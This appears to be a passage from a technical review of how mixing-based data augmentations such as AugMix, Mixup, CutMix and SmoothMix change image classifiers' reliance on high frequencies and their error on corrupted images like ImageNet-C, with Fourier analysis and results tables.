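A common explanation for these results is that the three methods differ in how much they reduce a network's dependence on fine detail.

1. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way rely on high-frequency detail, because it helps to predict the label.
2. Many corruptions disturb that detail.
3. An augmentation improves accuracy on a corruption only if it makes the network less sensitive at the frequencies that the corruption disturbs.
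4. AugMix does this over much of the spectrum, Mixup does it only in part, and CutMix does not do it.

If all four claims hold, CutMix should lower clean error and barely change error on corrupted images, as happened on ImageNet. Experiments support the claims about classifiers and corruptions fairly well. However, the link between frequency sensitivity and accuracy does not hold for fog, and few experiments have measured the frequency sensitivity of networks trained with Mixup or CutMix.

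### How much classifiers use high frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness across an image, and a high-pass filter keeps rapid ones. After severe low-pass filtering, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 categories. After severe high-pass filtering, a person could see almost nothing in the photographs, but accuracy reached 50%.

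High frequencies therefore carry a lot of information about the label, but much of it duplicates what the low frequencies carry. In another of their experiments, a filter in front of the network kept only the 45 by 45 lowest-frequency wave patterns out of 224 by 224, or about 4%. Clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 70.8%. An ordinary network could do almost as well without most of the fine detail, but ordinary training doesn't discourage it from using that detail.

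In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original to a person, and a high-frequency part, in which a person could make out very little. For some images, a ResNet-18 classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly, which directly shows the network using high-frequency information. They selected the eight examples they print, so these show that this happens but not how often.

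Wang and colleagues also trained the same network on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested it on complete pictures. Training on the low frequencies gave between 62% and 77% accuracy, depending on the cutoff. Training on the high frequencies gave between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%. Yin and colleagues obtained 50% from high frequencies, but they tested their networks on filtered photographs as well as training on them. What the network of Wang and colleagues had learned from fine detail alone was of little use on complete pictures.

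Networks also differ in which frequencies affect them. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this without adding noise. For each image, they computed how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, applied the Fourier transform to those responses, and calculated the share of the total in each frequency band. These shares depended on the dataset, the training method and the network design. Ordinarily trained ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, not just the highest ones, so a finding about a small CIFAR network may not carry over to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

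### Which frequencies the corruptions disturb

Yin and colleagues measured how a corruption changes the spectrum by subtracting the original picture from the corrupted one, applying the Fourier transform to the difference, and averaging over the test images. Gaussian noise has about the same strength at all frequencies, but photographs are stronger at low frequencies, so noise does most harm to fine detail. For example, if a photograph has strength 100 at a low frequency and 2 at a high one, noise of strength 5 is 5% as strong as the picture at the low frequency and two and a half times as strong at the high one.

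Blur also acts mainly on high frequencies, while fog and changes of contrast mostly alter low ones. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, made the same measurement on ImageNet-C and ranked the corruptions by the share of the change that lies in high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here x is the photograph, C(x) is its corrupted version, H is a high-pass filter, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. Noise and blur, which make up seven of the 15 corruptions, had a larger share of their strength at high frequencies than fog, frost, brightness and contrast. Many corruptions therefore disturb fine detail, but at least four of the 15 mainly disturb something else, and a network that only ignored fine detail would gain nothing on those.

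### Fourier heat maps and training on noise

To make a Fourier heat map, the researcher scales each wave pattern to the same norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and adds it to the test images with a random sign. Each point on the map shows the error for one pattern, with the lowest frequencies at the centre by convention and the highest at the edge. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Over 1,024 pixels, this norm gives a typical change of 4/32, or 0.125, per pixel, which is about 32 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

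The ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Two other networks, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially, were much less sensitive at high frequencies but somewhat worse than the ordinary network at the very lowest. A further test used random noise confined to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but they did far better at high frequencies.

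If sensitivity determines accuracy, noise training should help against noise and blur and hurt against fog and contrast. The table gives accuracy on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, averaged over the five severities. The low-pass column is for a network that receives only the lowest-frequency 15 by 15 of the 32 by 32 patterns. The last column is for AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast changes; AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment.

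| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
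| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |

Noise training raised accuracy by 25 points on shot noise but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The low-pass filter produced the same kind of trade-off without any noise, which is good evidence that frequency is the cause. On ImageNet, noise training similarly raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. A filter that removed the lowest frequencies raised accuracy to 64.6% on fog and 49.1% on contrast but lowered it on noise and blur.

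The prediction is less accurate for blur. Glass blur and defocus blur both remove fine detail, but noise training helped greatly on glass blur and slightly lowered accuracy on defocus blur. Learning to cope with unwanted detail seems to differ somewhat from learning to classify images that lack detail.

AutoAugment largely avoids the trade-off. It improved clean accuracy and robustness to every corruption in the table except pixelation. On ImageNet, its heat map had the largest region of low error around the centre, which means that it was relatively robust at low and middle frequencies. Yin and colleagues concluded that varied augmentation gives broader protection than a single kind of noise. They also report that AutoAugment made the network more sensitive than ordinary training did at some frequencies, so a network can improve on nearly all the corruptions without improving at every frequency.

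### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

Making a network less sensitive to the frequencies in a corruption does not guarantee robustness to that corruption. Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of fog, a low-frequency corruption, at every frequency and trained a network on random noise with the same strengths. The network's heat map showed that it became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog got worse at every severity.

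| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.29 |
| Trained on fog noise (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.26 |

At the highest severity of fog, the error more than doubled, from 25.7% to 53.7%. This is the clearest evidence against the simple form of the frequency explanation, because the network became less sensitive at the frequencies that fog disturbs but still recognised fewer foggy pictures.

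Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies differ from high ones because the low ones contain most of what identifies an object. A network can learn to ignore fine detail with a modest loss of accuracy, but it cannot learn to ignore broad shapes. A second possible reason is that an image depends on more than the strengths of its frequencies. An image of a single bright dot on a black background contains every frequency at equal strength, as random noise does on average, but the two look very different. Fog noise matches real fog in the strengths of its frequencies but not in how the waves line up.

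Saikia and colleagues found that a different low-frequency augmentation does help. They took a ResNet-18 already trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet categories and trained it further on images with altered contrast, which mainly changes low frequencies. Its average error across all the corruptions fell from 40.9% to 39.1%, while its clean error stayed at 11.8%. It improved on fog, frost, brightness and some of the noise corruptions, but got worse on blur. Contrast changes improved accuracy on fog and fog noise reduced it, although both act on similar frequencies, so the effect of an augmentation depends on how it changes those frequencies as well as which ones it changes.

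### AugMix's heat maps

Hendrycks and colleagues made heat maps on CIFAR-10 for three Wide ResNets: one with ordinary training, one with Cutout and one with AugMix. The ordinary network was robust to low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80% at high frequencies. Cutout made little difference. The AugMix network was still robust at low frequencies and far more robust than the other two at middle and high frequencies. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) also describes an ordinary network as robust at low frequencies and vulnerable at high frequencies.

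Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) report error rates from such maps in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*. With waves of norm 2, half the strength that Yin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the average error over all frequencies was 46% for ordinary training and 28% for AugMix. At the worst frequency, the error was 88% for ordinary training and 83% for AugMix. AugMix thus reduces sensitivity over much of the spectrum, but at some frequencies the network is almost as easy to disrupt as with ordinary training.

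Some of this reduction may come from AugMix blending displaced copies of one picture. A copy shifted by one pixel lines up almost perfectly with the original for slow changes in brightness, but it is exactly out of step with a pattern that alternates every pixel. In a blend with weight 0.75 on the original and 0.25 on the shifted copy, a wave with a period of 32 pixels keeps 99% of its power (its squared strength), while a wave with a period of two pixels keeps (0.75 − 0.25)², or 25%. Such a blend weakens fine detail but preserves broad shapes, and because the label stays at 100%, the network has to recognise the object with less fine detail than usual.

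This calculation covers only one operation, and others, such as posterizing, have the opposite effect because they add sharp steps in brightness. But it is consistent with a result from Soklaski and colleagues. Training with a version of AugMix restricted to rotating, shearing and shifting reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 15.2%, most of the way to the 10.9% of full AugMix.

The ImageNet evidence is much weaker. *PixMix* (2021), the source of the ImageNet comparison in the previous section, proposes its own augmentation and also tests networks on patterns of a single spatial frequency. The error on these images was 80% with ordinary training and 76% with AugMix. That version of AugMix had no consistency loss, which may partly explain why the improvement was small. However, its mCE was seven points lower than the ordinary network's, and a four-point reduction in sensitivity to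 single frequencies does not obviously explain that difference.

### What Mixup does to each frequency

The effect of Mixup on the spectrum can be calculated exactly. The Fourier transform of a weighted sum of two images is the same weighted sum of their transforms, so at any frequency f the mixed image contains λX₁(f) + (1 − λ)X₂(f). Here X₁(f) and X₂(f) are complex numbers that record how strong each image's wave is and where its peaks fall. The power is the squared size of this sum:

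|λX₁ + (1 − λ)X₂|² = λ²|X₁|² + (1 − λ)²|X₂|² + 2λ(1 − λ) Re(X₁X₂*)

where Re means the real part and the star marks the complex conjugate. The last term is positive where the peaks of the two waves coincide and negative where the peaks of one fall on the troughs of the other. For two unrelated images neither case is more likely, so on average the term is zero. If P(f) is the average power of the training images at frequency f, the expected power of the mixed image is

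[λ² + (1 − λ)²] × P(f)

As a check, suppose both images have a wave of strength 10 and λ = 0.75. If the peaks coincide, the mixed wave has strength 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 and power 100. If the peaks of one wave meet the troughs of the other, it has strength 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 and power 25. The average power is 62.5, which matches the formula's (0.5625 + 0.0625) × 100.

The factor in square brackets does not contain f, so Mixup reduces the power at every frequency by the same proportion, to one half at λ = 0.5 and to 82% at λ = 0.9. The exception is average brightness, which is never negative, so the last term does not cancel. Averaged over the random draws of λ, the factor is (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is two thirds at α = 1 and about 86% at α = 0.2. On average, a mixed image has lower contrast at all scales, and the method itself does not favour low frequencies.

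The second image also interferes with the first, but unlike noise, it does so equally across frequencies on average. With λ = 0.75, the first image has nine times the power of the second at every frequency. Gaussian noise overwhelms high frequencies and barely affects low ones, so a network trained on it can do well by relying less on fine detail. Relying less on fine detail doesn't help with mixup, since fine detail in a mixed image is no less reliable than coarse shape.

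Mixup's gains are consistent with this calculation, since it improved accuracy on both noise and contrast changes, whereas noise training improved accuracy on noise but reduced it on contrast changes. Mixup's robustness to noise must therefore come from something other than a shift towards low frequencies. Its gain on contrast is easier to understand, because the network trains on many images of reduced contrast.

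### Tests on Mixup- and CutMix-trained networks

The heat maps of Hendrycks and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Soklaski and colleagues do not cover Mixup or CutMix. The argument's claims about these two are therefore largely inferred from the methods' mediocre results or from CutMix's resemblance to Cutout. A few other experiments provide more direct evidence.

*PixMix* gives the most direct evidence on CutMix. On images disturbed by patterns of a single frequency, the CutMix network had an error of 80%, the same as the ordinary network, although its clean error was a point lower. The frequency explanation predicts this result. It is also plausible because the fine detail and broad shape within each region still come from the same photograph, so training does not discourage the network from using either. The border of the patch does add some high frequencies.

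The evidence on Mixup is conflicting. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Mixup at α = 0.5 and tracked its accuracy on the low- and high-frequency components of the images. Its overall accuracy was similar to that of a network trained without Mixup, but it learned much more from the high frequencies. They find this unsurprising because Mixup does not encourage the use of low frequencies, and they suggest that any gain in accuracy probably comes from greater use of fine detail.

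*FMix* (2020), which proposes another way of mixing images, compared networks under uniform random noise. Like Gaussian noise, this noise contains all frequencies. The Mixup network did better than the CutMix network and the baseline. The paper attributes this to mixed images resembling noisy ones, so that the network already makes sensible predictions on noisy images.

These results are compatible, because a network can use high-frequency detail without being misled when unrelated detail covers it. Mixup arguably trains networks to do this, since every mixed image overlays the detail of one photograph on that of another. This would also explain why Mixup gained more on noise than on blur in *PixMix*, because noise adds unrelated detail, whereas blur removes detail that the network has learned to use. The experiment of Chun and colleagues did not show this difference.

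The frequency explanation's claim about Mixup is partly right, but for the wrong reason. Mixup improves accuracy on noise even though it does not reduce a network's use of high frequencies.

### Shifting a network towards low frequencies

Researchers have also changed a network's reliance on different frequencies on purpose, which is a better test than comparing methods that differ in many ways. Ngnawé, Abemgnigni and colleagues (2023), in *Robustmix*, altered Mixup so that it favours low frequencies:

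1. Draw a random cutoff c that separates low frequencies from high ones.
2. Mix the low frequencies of two images with weight λ_L and the high frequencies with a separately drawn weight λ_H, then add the two results.
3. Calculate λ_c, the share of the energy (the total squared strength) of ordinary photographs that lies below the cutoff.
4. Give the first image the label weight λ_c λ_L + (1 − λ_c) λ_H, and give the second image the rest.

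Suppose the first image is a boathouse and the second a dog, with λ_L = 0.8, λ_H = 0.1 and λ_c = 0.95. The boathouse supplies 80% of the broad shapes and 10% of the fine detail. Its label weight is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 76.5%. A network that relied on the fine detail would predict "dog" and be penalized. Because most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies, λ_c is usually large, and the label mostly reflects the low-frequency mixture.

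The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, together with simplified versions of the method.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 600 epochs | 76.3 | 78.1 |
| Mixup, 600 epochs | 78.2 | 67.5 |
| RobustMix, 600 epochs | 77.1 | 61.2 |
| RobustMix with c in place of λ_c in the label | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Low frequencies of one image, high frequencies of the other, label by λ_c | 68.6 | 75.3 |
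| The same, label by c | 74.8 | 77.5 |

RobustMix had an mCE 6.3 points lower than Mixup's. The variant in the fourth row uses the same kind of mixed images as full RobustMix, but it sets the label weight of the low frequencies to the cutoff, which undervalues them. Its mCE is almost identical to Mixup's. Only the label weights differ between the two versions of RobustMix, so this is strong evidence that reliance on low frequencies reduces errors on corrupted images. Frequency alone is not sufficient, though, as the variants in the last two rows, which swap whole bands between the images instead of blending them, lose most of the benefit.

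RobustMix was more robust than Mixup, but its clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower. In a larger network, EfficientNet-B5, both methods had a clean accuracy of 83.3%, and mCE was 58.9 for Mixup and 51.7 for RobustMix. The paper reports mCE but not the error on each corruption, so it is unclear whether performance on fog and contrast improved along with performance on noise and blur. Ngnawé and colleagues also tested ResNet-50s on photographs passed through a low-pass filter. As the filter removed more detail, the RobustMix network kept more of its accuracy than the Mixup network.

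Mixup lowered mCE by 8.8 points after 200 epochs and by 10.6 after 600, compared with less than 6 points in the three earlier ImageNet experiments. Its benefit evidently varies more with training than those experiments suggested.

*HybridAugment++*, by Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, uses a blunter way to make high frequencies unreliable. The simplest version of its method for pairs of images blurs one image, adds the fine detail of another, and keeps the blurred image's label. Across the four CIFAR-10 networks that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the mean error on corrupted images was 18.3%, about 11 points lower than with ordinary training and five lower than with Mixup. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.2 points on three of the networks and did not change on the fourth, roughly the reverse of CutMix's effect on them.

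Saikia and colleagues discouraged their networks from using fine detail. They added a total variation penalty, which smooths the first layer's output by penalizing differences between neighbouring values. They also trained some networks further on images with Gaussian noise and blur. The errors on corrupted images given here are plain averages for a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet categories.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Error on corrupted images (%) |
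|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 49.9 |
| AugMix | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| AugMix with smoothness penalty | 14.8 | 35.9 |
| AugMix, then noise and blur | 13.2 | 32.5 |
| AugMix with smoothness penalty, then noise and blur | 16.0 | 31.5 |

Each step away from high frequencies reduced the average error on corrupted images and raised clean error. The last two rows are somewhat weaker evidence because ImageNet-C contains both Gaussian noise and blur, and Yucel and colleagues criticise the paper for this. The smoothness penalty has no such overlap. It improved performance on all the corruptions that affect high frequencies and worsened it on brightness, contrast and fog, as the frequency explanation predicts.

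These experiments suggest why clean accuracy and corruption robustness can diverge. Fine detail helps a network classify clean photographs, so a method that teaches the network to ignore it usually loses some clean accuracy. A method that preserves fine detail, like CutMix, can improve clean accuracy without helping on corrupted images. The tradeoff is avoidable, since AugMix lowered both clean error and corruption error in the same table.

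### Heat maps as predictors of robustness

Under a stronger version of the frequency explanation, a researcher could predict a network's corruption error from its heat map. Soklaski and colleagues tested something close to this by adding wave patterns, the kind of disturbance a heat map uses, to the operations AugMix applies during training. They trained each Wide ResNet four times and averaged the results. The heat-map columns give the mean error over all frequencies at norm 2.

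| Training | CIFAR-10 heat map (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100 heat map (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 27.0 | 74 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 28 | 10.9 | 58 | 36.3 |
| AugMix with wave patterns | 9 | 9.9 | 31 | 34.8 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary training with AugMix lowered the heat-map error by 18 points and the error on corrupted images by 16. Adding the wave patterns lowered the heat-map error by another 19 points, but the error on corrupted images by only one. This may be partly because AugMix's corrupted error on CIFAR-10 was already within six points of its clean error, which left little room for improvement. But on CIFAR-100, where the gap was still 12 points, a 27-point drop in heat-map error came with a drop of only 1.5 points in corrupted error.

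The wave patterns helped most against severe noise and some digital corruptions, but they reduced robustness to contrast changes and impulse noise. Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether robustness to waves in one part of the spectrum reliably indicates robustness to corruptions made up of those waves. Their results suggest that the link is loose, and that most of AugMix's benefit on corrupted images does not depend on how flat its heat map is.

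The ImageNet results in *PixMix* show the same loose connection. The order of the methods agrees on both tests, but the sizes do not.

| Training (ResNet-50) | Error on single-frequency patterns (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 78.2 |
| CutMix | 80 | 77.8 |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 76 | 71.0 |
| PixMix | 47 | 65.8 |

PixMix lowered the single-frequency error by 33 points and mCE by 12.4, while AugMix lowered them by 4 and 7.2. CutMix left both almost unchanged. Judging by these four rows, a network is unlikely to do much better on ImageNet-C unless it becomes less sensitive to single frequencies, but the size of that reduction is a poor predictor of how much better it will do.

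## The edges that CutMix adds to training images

The rectangle that CutMix pastes into a training image leaves a sharp seam that natural photographs lack. One explanation for CutMix's poor results on corrupted images is that this seam adds high-frequency content, which the network learns to use or tolerate in a way that raises its error on those images. However, the seam may add very little high-frequency content, and even a large addition might not harm the network.

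Lee, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *SmoothMix*, call the abrupt border around a CutMix patch the "strong-edge" problem. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) lists it among CutMix's known problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that the sudden change in pixel values may disturb the network's local filters, and that the network may learn to use the border as a cue. As evidence, they drew boxes on a few test photographs and mapped the regions that contributed most to each prediction. A network trained on hard-edged patches concentrated on the boxes more than one trained on soft-edged patches did. But CutMix gives the patch a share of the label, so a network trained with it has good reason to look at rectangles. The maps suggest that the network notices the boxes, but they don't show that this raises its error on noise or fog.

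Natural photographs also contain sharp edges, such as the outline of a roof against the sky, but a CutMix seam is unusual because it runs exactly along the pixel grid and cuts through objects at random. Away from the seam, every small region is an unaltered piece of a photograph, which is why Yun and colleagues describe CutMix images as locally more natural than Mixup images.

### The spectrum of a seam

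The high-frequency content of a seam can be calculated for a single row of 224 pixels, the usual width of an ImageNet training image. Suppose that a patch covers half the row, and that each of its 112 pixels is brighter by the same amount d than the pixel it replaces. The change to the row is a block of 112 pixels of height d, with zeros elsewhere. At k waves per row, its Fourier transform is

X(k) = d × (1 + z + z² + … + z¹¹¹), where z = e^(−2πik/224)

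The bracket is a geometric series, which adds up to (1 − z¹¹²)/(1 − z). Since z¹¹² is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k, the transform is zero at every even k above 0. At odd k the numerator is 2 and the denominator has size 2 sin(πk/224), which gives

|X(k)| = d / sin(πk/224)

Sliding the block along the row shifts the waves without changing their strength, so the formula also holds for a patch in the middle of the row with a seam on each side. The table leaves out k = 0, which is only a change in average brightness.

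| Waves per row (odd k) | Wavelength in pixels | Strength | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 71.3d | 81.1% |
| 3 | 75 | 23.8d | 9.0% |
| 5 | 45 | 14.3d | 3.2% |
| 7 | 32 | 10.2d | 1.7% |
| 9 to 55 | 25 to 4 | 7.9d to 1.4d | 4.5% |
| 57 to 111 | under 4 | 1.4d to 1.0d | 0.6% |

About 95% of the energy is in the first four waves, which are at least 32 pixels long. They represent the patch as a broad bright area. Waves shorter than four pixels hold 0.6%.

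The tail also falls slowly. Below about k = 50 its strength is close to 71d/k, so it halves each time the frequency doubles. The wave strengths of natural photographs fall at about the same rate, partly because photographs contain many edges. Unlike Gaussian noise, a seam therefore adds high frequencies in roughly the same proportions as photographs already have. A real patch also differs from its background in texture, but that difference is ordinary photographic detail.

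The seam does add high-frequency content, but only a small amount. This result gives little information about the input to an individual filter, because the Fourier transform describes a whole row of pixels and a filter covers only a few. In a 224 by 224 image with a 112 by 112 patch, 444 pixels of the patch touch the seam. These make up 0.9% of the image, or 1.8% with the pixels just outside the patch. The first layer of a ResNet-50 uses 7 by 7 filters, which straddle the seam at about 5% of their positions. At those positions, the step may well be the strongest feature the filter covers. Deeper layers combine information from larger areas, so the seam falls within the input area of more of their units. Based on the spectrum, CutMix is unlikely to change the overall balance of frequencies much, but some filters could still become tuned to seams.

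### Blur, noise and the comparison with Cutout

In Chun and colleagues' ImageNet results, CutMix did slightly better than standard training on blur and worse on noise and digital corruptions. This doesn't fit the idea that CutMix makes networks depend on fine edges, because blur removes those edges and should then hurt the networks most.

CutMix's CE on blur fell by 1.76 points, less than the 2.3 to 3.7 points expected from its better clean accuracy. The network therefore became slightly more sensitive to blur, but the shortfall was at most two points, compared with at least 4.6 points on noise and 6.0 on the digital corruptions.

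A defender of the seam explanation could reply that noise creates false edges, and that pixelation and JPEG compression create small square blocks with straight borders. A network that relies on edges might then be hurt more by false edges than by missing ones. This is possible, but the defender would have to give up the explanation's most direct prediction.

Cutout is a useful comparison because it also adds an edge, where the photograph meets a blank square. The table gives the change in CE compared with standard training in the same ImageNet experiment. A positive number means more errors.

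| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | +1.36 | −1.26 | +0.35 | +1.63 | +0.46 |
| CutMix | +2.30 | −1.76 | −0.88 | +3.71 | +0.74 |
| ShakeDrop | −2.45 | −3.21 | −3.43 | −1.55 | −2.68 |
| CutMix with ShakeDrop | −1.52 | −2.45 | −3.95 | −3.17 | −2.86 |

Cutout's effects were similar to CutMix's but weaker, with worse results on noise and digital corruptions and better results on blur. It did much more damage on CIFAR-100, where it raised the error on noisy images from 74.62% to 89.77% and the blur, weather and digital errors by between 3.6 and 4.6 points. Clean error was almost unchanged, at 16.53% with Cutout and 16.45% without.

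Harmful seams might explain why neither Cutout nor CutMix prepares a network for noise, but the methods share two other properties that might also explain it. Both hide part of the object, so the network has to classify from what remains, and both leave the remaining pixels unchanged. The second photograph and the mixed label are not needed for the failure, since Cutout has neither.

The ShakeDrop results count against a strong version of the seam explanation. Adding CutMix to ShakeDrop left mCE about the same and lowered the CE on digital corruptions by a further 1.62 points, although CutMix on its own had raised it. The training images had the same kind of seams whether CutMix was used alone or with ShakeDrop, so any harm from the seams depends on the rest of the training.

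The single-frequency test in *PixMix* points the same way, because its CutMix network was no more sensitive to such patterns than the ordinary one.

### SmoothMix

The direct way to test the explanation is to soften the seam and measure the error on corrupted images. Lee and colleagues designed two soft masks for this. The square mask resembles CutMix's rectangle, but the two photographs blend linearly in a band around the border. The circular mask is a Gaussian bump,

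G(x, y) = exp(−[(x − a)² + (y − b)²] / 2σ²)

where (a, b) is a random centre and σ is between a quarter and a half of the image's width. One photograph has weight G at each pixel and the other has weight 1 − G. The label weight is the average of G over the image.

On clean images, the circular mask performed about as well as CutMix on CIFAR-100 but worse on ImageNet. A PyramidNet-200 trained five times on CIFAR-100 had a mean error of 14.82% with the circular mask and 14.95% with CutMix, a difference well within the spread between runs. On ImageNet, the error was 22.34% with the circular mask, 21.40% with CutMix and 22.58% with Mixup. Softening the mask lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by nearly a point, leaving it close to Mixup's.

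On ImageNet-C, Lee and colleagues compared the circular mask with CutMix, using a CutMix network downloaded from the method's designers. The errors below are plain percentages, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | CutMix | SmoothMix, circular mask | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | 67.33 | 64.04 | −3.29 |
| Blur (4) | 65.47 | 65.89 | +0.42 |
| Weather (4) | 52.66 | 45.91 | −6.75 |
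| Digital (4) | 52.98 | 50.74 | −2.24 |
| Fog | 50.97 | 38.39 | −12.58 |
| Frost | 61.71 | 52.54 | −9.17 |
| Contrast | 55.23 | 48.39 | −6.84 |
| JPEG compression | 45.07 | 45.38 | +0.31 |

Lee and colleagues report that average error fell from 59.61% to 56.64% when the four corruption families are weighted equally. Averaged over the 15 individual corruptions, it fell from 59.1% to 56.2%, also about three points. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 19 corruptions, average error fell from 46.93% to 45.90%, with error on contrast falling by 7.7 points and error on impulse noise rising by 8.8.

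Lee and colleagues credit the soft edges for the gain on ImageNet-C, but the pattern of gains suggests a different cause. The largest gain was on fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, while hard and soft edges differ mainly at high frequencies. There was no gain on JPEG compression, which leaves straight block borders. Fog, frost, snow, contrast and the three kinds of noise account for essentially all of the net improvement, because the changes on the other eight corruptions cancel out. In the 2021 comparison, Mixup also made most of its gains over standard training on those seven corruptions.

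The circular mask is closer to Mixup with a varying λ than to CutMix with a softer border, because it blends the two photographs over most of the image. When the bump is in the middle of the image, more than four fifths of the pixels give each photograph between 10% and 90% of the weight, at either end of the range of σ. The experiment changed both the edge and the amount of blending, and the blending is more likely to have caused the gain.

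Lee and colleagues also trained with batches of 128 images, while the CutMix recipe uses 256. They give no corruption results for Mixup or ordinary training in the same set-up.

### HMix and GMix

In *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, Park, Yun and Chun (2022) tested two hybrids of CutMix and Mixup that better separate the effect of the edge from the effect of blending.

HMix pastes a smaller box than CutMix and blends the two photographs everywhere outside it. For an image of side N, the box has side N√(r(1 − λ)), and outside it the first photograph has weight λ/(1 − (1 − λ)r). Setting r = 0 gives Mixup and r = 1 gives CutMix. Park and colleagues used r = 0.75 on ImageNet. With λ = 0.5, the box then covers 37.5% of the image, and the rest is 80% the first photograph and 20% the second. The box still has a hard border, but pixel values change 80% as much across it as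 they do in CutMix.

GMix has no box. It picks a random point p and gives the first photograph the weight

M(i) = 1 − exp(−π‖i − p‖² / (2(1 − λ)N²))

at pixel i, so the second photograph fades out gradually around p. With λ = 0.5 this is a Gaussian bump with σ of about 0.4N, in the middle of SmoothMix's range.

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs with each method. Their accuracies are converted to errors here, in percent.

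| Training | Hard border | Where the photographs blend | Clean error | Error on ImageNet-C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | nowhere | 24.32 | 57.43 | 33.11 |
| CutMix | yes | nowhere | 21.96 | 55.82 | 33.86 |
| HMix | yes, lower step | outside the box | 21.62 | 53.63 | 32.01 |
| GMix | no | almost everywhere | 21.87 | 54.03 | 32.16 |
| Mixup | no | everywhere | 22.22 | 48.27 | 26.05 |

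The hard border explains at most a small part of CutMix's weakness in these comparisons. If it were the main cause, GMix should have clearly beaten HMix, but HMix did better by 0.4 points, a difference too small to mean much with one network per method. Both improved on CutMix by about two points, and both blend the photographs over a large part of the image. GMix has no more of an edge than Mixup, yet its error on corrupted images was 5.8 points higher than Mixup's.

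The hard box improved accuracy when Park and colleagues blanked out the centre of the test images. Accuracy was 71.51% with CutMix, 71.13% with HMix and 62.76% with GMix. GMix never hides a region completely, so the network gets less training on images with a missing region.

Park and colleagues explain the ranking without mentioning seams. They show that training on mixed images is approximately the same as ordinary training plus penalties on how strongly the output reacts to pairs of pixels. The weight of the penalty on pixels j and k is the average of (1 − M(j))(1 − M(k)) over random masks. With Mixup at λ = 0.5, this is 0.25 for every pair. With CutMix, the product is 1 if both pixels lie in the patch and 0 otherwise, so neighbouring pixels get a large weight, and pixels farther apart along a row than the patch's side get none. HMix and GMix lie in between. Park and colleagues argue that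 corruptions such as noise destroy local detail, so relationships between distant pixels matter more on ImageNet-C, and that this favours Mixup.

The ranking in the table is consistent with this, but one step is hard to follow. A penalty normally discourages whatever it applies to, and Park and colleagues measured smaller reactions to nearby pairs in their CutMix network. This suggests that the network depends less on local detail, but their explanation of the ImageNet-C results seems to work only if it depends more.

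### Changing only the seam

SmoothMix's square mask comes closer to changing only the seam. On CIFAR-100 it had a clean error of 14.74%, compared with 14.47% for CutMix and 16.45% for the ordinary network, so a soft border kept most of CutMix's clean gain. Lee and colleagues used the circular mask in all their later tests, including those on corrupted images, because its clean error was lower.

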